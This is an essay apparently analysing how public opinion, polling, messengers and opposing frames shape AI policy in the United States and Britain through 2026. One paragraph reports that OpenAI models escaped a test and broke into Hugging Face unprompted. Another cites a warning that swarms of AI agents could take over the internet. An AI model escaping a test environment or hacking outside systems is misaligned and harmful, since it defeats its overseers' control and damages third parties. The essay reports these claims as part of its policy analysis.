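Efforts to influence AI policy by persuading the public assume that governments respond to public opinion. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known study of this question. It examined 1,779 proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002, comparing survey support among people on middle and high incomes with whether the government adopted each proposal within four years. Considered alone, the preferences of average citizens seemed to matter, but their influence fell almost to zero once Gilens and Page accounted for the preferences of the affluent and of organised interest groups.

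Critics point out that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalysed the data in 2017 and found that the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. The affluent got their way on 53 percent of those and the middle-income group on 47 percent. So average citizens may get what they want more often than the main result implies, but partly because richer people happen to agree with them.

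Gilens and Page also found that when 80 percent of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43 percent of the time. Support for AI safety rules often reaches that level in polls, but by this record the rules would still fail more often than not. Blocking a change is easier than making one, as opponents of the American moratorium on state AI laws found. Governments have also been pushing for lighter AI rules, while citizens in six countries were far less enthusiastic, according to AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (July 2025).

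Issue salience accounts for much of the gap between public opinion and policy. In a district of 100,000 voters, suppose 80,000 support a strict AI law and 8,000 oppose it. If 1 percent of the supporters would change their vote over the law and 15 percent of the opponents would, perhaps because they work in the industry, a representative who backs it gains 800 votes and loses 1,200. If the share of supporters who would change their vote rises to 2 percent, she gains 1,600 votes, a net gain of 400, even though nobody's opinion of the law has changed. In a 2003 review of research on the subject, Paul Burstein found that public opinion had more effect on policy when the issue was salient.

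There is some evidence that the public can draw lawmakers' attention to AI. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about five million public tweets about AI with those of members of Congress between 2017 and 2020. Public discussion tended to come before lawmakers' discussion when it was about AI's economic effects, but not when it was about ethics. This is consistent with the strength of messages about jobs, though the order of the tweets doesn't prove that the public influenced lawmakers, and both might have been following the news.

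Stevens and Willems, in *Information, politicization and reputation*, studied 158 interest groups and 65 policy issues and found that groups gained more influence over the European Commission's agenda by emphasising their audience's support than by emphasising expertise. How well this worked depended on how salient the issue was and how many other groups were involved. García Martínez takes opinion polls and recent newspaper articles to her meetings for a similar reason, and parliamentarians often ask to keep the articles.

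Companies have much more access to ministers than campaign groups do. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the technology department, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while all non-industry organisations combined had 28. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and the experiments by Camp and colleagues suggest that getting a meeting doesn't guarantee a lobbyist a result. But those experiments concerned bills that legislators were already considering, so they couldn't detect whether lobbyists had kept a proposal from becoming a bill.

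## Messengers, events and opposing frames

García Martínez reports that parliamentarians took the danger of AI more seriously when she showed them a list of eminent signatories than when she made much the same claim herself. News and replies from people who disagree also affect how people hear a warning. In September 2026, the extinction frame drew new messengers, a burst of news and a presidential rebuttal within a few weeks, while pollsters were asking Americans what they thought.

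### A warning that cost its author money

Listeners judge a speaker partly by whether he knows the subject and partly by whether he has a reason to mislead them. In 1951 the Yale psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to trusted or distrusted sources. At first, more students changed their minds when the source was trusted. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with the source.

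Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model is trained on vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, he accused both companies in a post on X of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

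Coxon also gave up money by leaving Anthropic after four months, because employees have to stay six months to keep their shares. Economists call an act like this a costly signal, because someone who was only pretending would be unlikely to give up the money. Most of the researchers who had earlier left big AI companies over safety stayed for years and cashed out first, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*.

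Coxon still holds OpenAI stock, which complicates the signal. If his warning led to a slowdown, the shares might fall, and the warning would have cost him even more. If it convinced investors that AI companies were building something immensely powerful, the shares might rise. There is no sign that he was thinking about either outcome, but sceptics who regard extinction talk as marketing can point to the stock.

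When a researcher gives up money to warn about AI, that is good evidence that he is sincere but much weaker evidence that he is right. A listener might start out 50 percent confident that a researcher who warns of extinction means it. If sincere researchers are ten times as likely as insincere ones to resign and give up their shares, his doing so raises her confidence in his sincerity to 91 percent. But if she thinks the danger has a 20 percent chance of being real when the speaker is sincere and a 5 percent chance when he isn't, her belief in the danger rises only from 12.5 percent to about 19 percent. To go much higher, she would have to trust AI researchers' judgement about the future more.

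Coxon's most quoted sentence was about what people inside the companies believe, which an insider is well placed to know. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 percent in a public reply to Coxon, writing that "Jacob is correct here". He also admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. The admission was awkward for Anthropic because Hubinger still worked there. His reply is less useful as a second opinion on the danger itself, since the two men had worked at the same company and had presumably heard the same arguments.

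### When the chief executives agree

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him (AFP, *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree*, 2026). Amodei made the most alarming claim, that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026).

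In 2023 Amodei still saw little sense in slowing AI, because models were too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive people in serious ways, according to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026). An executive who comes to support a policy that restrains his own company is more persuasive than one who supported it all along. But a slowdown that binds every company hurts each of them far less than stopping alone would. Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step regardless of what its rivals did, which was to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such access might embarrass a company, but it doesn't slow AI development by itself.

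Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, took the sceptical view that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. A truce would save the companies money, but they could want one for that reason and also be frightened.

In a Politico poll taken just after Amodei's essay, about half of Americans surveyed thought that AI executives sincerely believed their warnings, while 26 percent called the warnings marketing, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. Yet *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These findings are compatible, since people can believe that an executive fears the technology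 he is building and still not want him in charge of it. Such executives may be ideal messengers for a campaigner who wants government regulation, because their warnings are believable and their record is an argument against letting them regulate themselves.

Experiments on messengers have found smaller effects. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, attributed the same texts about AI's environmental effects to either a scientist or a journalist. Of the many outcomes they measured, the attribution affected only how much people liked AI-enabled fridges. But a scientist and a journalist who reports on scientists are rather similar messengers, and neither stood to lose anything by making the claims.

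Another approach is to cite many experts at once. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI intended for social good. Campaigners can't easily use such messages about extinction risk, because scientists' estimates of it range from 0 to 70 percent. They can truthfully say that many researchers take the risk seriously, but that is a weaker message.

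### Focusing events

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland examined how disasters change what governments pay attention to. He focused on what he called focusing events, typically disasters such as earthquakes and oil spills. These events are sudden and fairly rare, and they do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and officials learn about it at almost the same time, which makes it hard for officials to manage the story.

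Coxon's resignation is an odd fit for Birkland's definition, since it harmed nobody and demonstrated nothing. OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face fits better, because it showed what AI agents could do unprompted. But the damage fell on a single company that most voters had probably never heard of. Neither firm knew about the break-in at first, and the public learned of it when OpenAI chose to disclose it.

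The warnings in September drew on that incident. Coxon called such attacks "warning shots", and Amodei wrote that nobody should dismiss the break-in as a one-off. A researcher who warned of rogue AI in 2023 had to ask listeners to imagine it, but Coxon could name a company that AI agents had hacked. The idea of a slowdown predated September. Anthropic had called in June for AI developers to slow or suspend their work, Altman had said in late July that they might need to slow down voluntarily, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for the US government to help pace development.

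The resignation coincided with a great deal of attention. In a four-day online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September, 69 percent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but the attention still seems greater than in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety's statement produced only a small peak in internet searches about extinction.

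### Fear that was already there

Public First, a London firm that polls for Politico, questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent chose the answer that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent that there is a significant risk of this, and 26 percent that there is a moderate risk. Politico added these figures together and reported that 63 percent of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day. People who chose "moderate" might have meant one chance in three or one in fifty.

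Other pollsters followed within days. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September and found that most worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent said a slowdown would be a good thing and 13 percent a bad one. When Quinnipiac offered four options on pace, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

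Americans were already frightened of AI before the warnings, so the warnings may not have caused their fear. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61% said AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). Reuters and Ipsos asked in August 2025 about the fear that AI "could risk the future of humankind" (Government Technology, *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?*). Quinnipiac asked repeatedly whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) gives the earlier results.

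The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey on the speed of AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked a similar question after the September warnings.

| Share of Americans who say that | Before the September warnings | After them |
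|---|---|---|
| AI could threaten humanity | 61% (May 2023), 58% (August 2025) | 63% |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| AI is developing too fast | 63% (February 2026) | 64% |
| AI is having a negative effect on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% |

Only the second and fourth rows compare one pollster's figures for the same question, and the change in the fourth is about the size of the poll's margin of error. The first row combines three question wordings, and the third combines two pollsters' figures. Still, it is striking that about as many Americans feared for humanity after a post with 125 million views as in 2023, before most of them had used a chatbot. The only large change in the table, an 11-point rise in people expecting more harm than good, came before the September warnings.

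Careless comparisons between polls could suggest a surge in concern even if there wasn't one. *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (The Hill, 2023) reports that when Quinnipiac asked 1,819 adults in May 2023 whether AI would threaten humanity or help it, 54 percent said it would threaten humanity. In September 2026, 73 percent told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A journalist might report that as a 19-point rise, even though the 2023 question made people choose between a threat and a benefit and the 2026 figure includes people who were only somewhat concerned.

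A dramatic event can't persuade people who already believe the message. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and said he couldn't control where AI was going. Another frightening headline would add little to what he believes, but he might respond more to suggestions for what he could do about AI.

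The event seems to have had more effect on people with power. The heads of rival companies publicly endorsed each other's proposals. On 15 September Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, headlined a Washington forum called the Pro-Human Assembly, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence earlier that month.

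It is harder to show that ordinary citizens demanded more. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), just under two thirds of adults already supported an immediate pause until developers proved advanced AI safe, and nearly three quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. A year later, Politico found 48 percent for a pause and 31 percent against. The lower support may reflect the wording of Politico's question, which set a pause against continuing for the sake of AI's benefits and so gave respondents a reason to choose either side.

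Answers to questions about losing control of AI vary even more. In August 2025, 67 percent of the 4,446 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people couldn't control (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025). In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent AI agents acting by themselves.

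Someone who fears both has to leave one out of an answer like that, and the same happens in surveys that ask people to pick their top few worries. If news about jobs and electricity bills gives a person two new worries, loss of control can drop off her list even though she fears it as much as before. Concern about loss of control, measured that way, could halve in a year while the share of people who fear for humanity's future stayed level.

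### When the other side answers

Most message tests show people one argument and measure the effect immediately, but in politics the other side replies. In experiments published in 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied this competitive framing using arguments about a plan to manage urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Some participants saw arguments on one side, and others saw competing arguments in various combinations. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people saw it, and competition changed the influence of framing but did not eliminate it.

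Suppose 50 percent of voters support an AI safety law. A campaign's message raises support to 60 percent among people who read nothing else, and the industry's reply lowers it to 43 percent among people who read only that. If the two effects add up, support among voters who read both will be 53 percent, a gain of three points rather than the ten measured for the campaign's message alone. More advertising would help the campaign reach voters before the reply does, but Chong and Druckman's results suggest that repetition doesn't reliably make up for a weak argument.

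Proponents of AI can respond to warnings by describing its benefits. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample, in which some participants read a text that framed AI as social progress and others read one that framed it as a Pandora's box. The first group was more supportive of AI on questions about developing, funding and banning it. The experiment also varied the pictures, which included menacing AIs from films, but these affected opinion only in combination with the text.

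The environmental experiment by Brodeur and colleagues is more informative because it had a group that read no message. It surveyed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. One text said that AI could cut the energy used in buildings, and another said that AI's energy use rivalled that of whole nations. The table shows how far each message moved people on scales from −100 to 100.

| Opinion | After the benefit message | After the harm message |
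|---|---|---|
| AI is good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental rules | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Government should subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 | −10.5 |

Both messages changed people's beliefs about the environment far more than their views on regulation. The harm message also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general. The benefit message's effects on that outlook and on views of regulation could both be due to chance. However, the harm message was about AI as a whole and the benefit message was about efficient buildings, so it's unsurprising that only the harm message clearly affected people's view of AI in general.

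No group read both texts. If the effects added up, reading both would raise support for regulation by only about one point, compared with 5.4 points for the harm message alone. But people don't simply add arguments together, and the harm message might have outweighed the other entirely. In the three-country study by Battiston and colleagues, a speech that gave both sides raised demand for intervention, though by less than the pessimistic speech did.

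### Safety against the race with China

The most common reply to AI safety campaigners is that a slowdown would let China win. In September, President Trump dismissed talk of AI escaping control as a conspiracy and said that slowing down would give China an advantage. Coxon had anticipated this argument and warned that companies were using excessive fear of China, and of OpenAI, to justify going faster.

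Taken at face value, the polls suggest the reply does not persuade the public. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent that it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. In an earlier poll from September 2023, YouGov put the "better us than China" argument to 1,118 Americans in five questions for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. Vox reported that a majority rejected the argument every time. In one question, 67 percent wanted limits on how powerful models can become even at the risk of American companies falling behind China, and 14 percent disagreed.

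The 73 percent result needs some caution, because the question didn't mention China and few people will say they oppose developing something responsibly. When CBS News and YouGov asked about China directly, Americans said the United States must develop AI faster than China does, though in the same poll they also wanted to slow AI down. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half rated competing with China as highly important, compared with eight in ten for human control, but people could rate both highly and many must have done so.

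People can consistently want both a slower race and an American win if they want both countries to slow down with America in front. But a government can't bring that about by itself, which makes the counter-frame effective. Its users need only suggest that slowing down won't produce safety, because China will build the same system anyway with less care, and they don't have to convince anyone that safety matters less than winning. Somebody who chose safety in the Reuters/Ipsos poll could accept that argument and oppose a pause. None of these polls asked whether people thought a slowdown in one country would work.

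Amodei took the argument seriously in his essay, where he wrote that not building the technology might place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she couldn't see why Americans should say, "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it." Her objection is moral and won't move an official who believes that China will go ahead regardless. Evidence that China might also slow down would be a better answer. The American and Chinese governments had begun a dialogue on AI by the autumn, according to the AI Safety Newsletter (2026), and campaigners who can point to any result from it will have less need to argue about who is ahead.

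### The midterm elections

At the end of September, about five weeks before the 3 November elections, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters. It found that 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligence and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026). By contrast, the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put tens of millions of dollars into electing candidates friendly to AI and lobbying for light regulation.

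Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the midterms. The Center for AI Safety announced in its AI Safety Newsletter that the results had favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. Transformer's more restrained analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, found that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well, but that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

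Those findings are compatible. Campaign groups choose whom to support, so a group that mostly backed candidates of the winning party would have a good record whatever the content of its advertisements. Nobody randomly assigned districts to receive messages about AI, and voters who dislike AI may have voted on prices, as the father who worried about his daughter's chatbot did. The safer conclusion is that tens of millions of dollars did not make enthusiasm for AI a winning position.

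Candidates have a strong incentive to choose messages that work, and they mostly led with present harms, which is consistent with the message tests. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, politicians of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, even though extinction had been widely covered in the news two months earlier.

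Campaigners now face the danger that AI safety becomes one party's cause. At the end of May 2026, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov (2026). In the AP-NORC poll after the September warnings, about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said it was developing too fast. The gap had apparently grown from five points to around 25, while the overall figure hardly changed. Part of the increase may come from comparing two pollsters. But Trump had spoken against a slowdown between the two polls, and many voters take their view of an unfamiliar policy from their party's leaders.

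Politico's figures suggest that the parties are similarly afraid of AI but disagree about what to do. On each side, 17 percent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58 percent supported a pause in development, compared with 44 percent of Trump voters. Another 40 percent of Trump voters wanted development to continue.

Neither party has yet won the public's trust on AI. About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on the issue, and 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling it. But from January any federal safety law will start in a Democratic Congress, so Republicans will hear about it mainly as a Democratic proposal, and it will need Trump's signature. A campaigner trying to reach Republicans would do better to have Bannon, or a Republican sponsor such as Josh Hawley, make the case than to improve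 the wording of a speech by Sanders.
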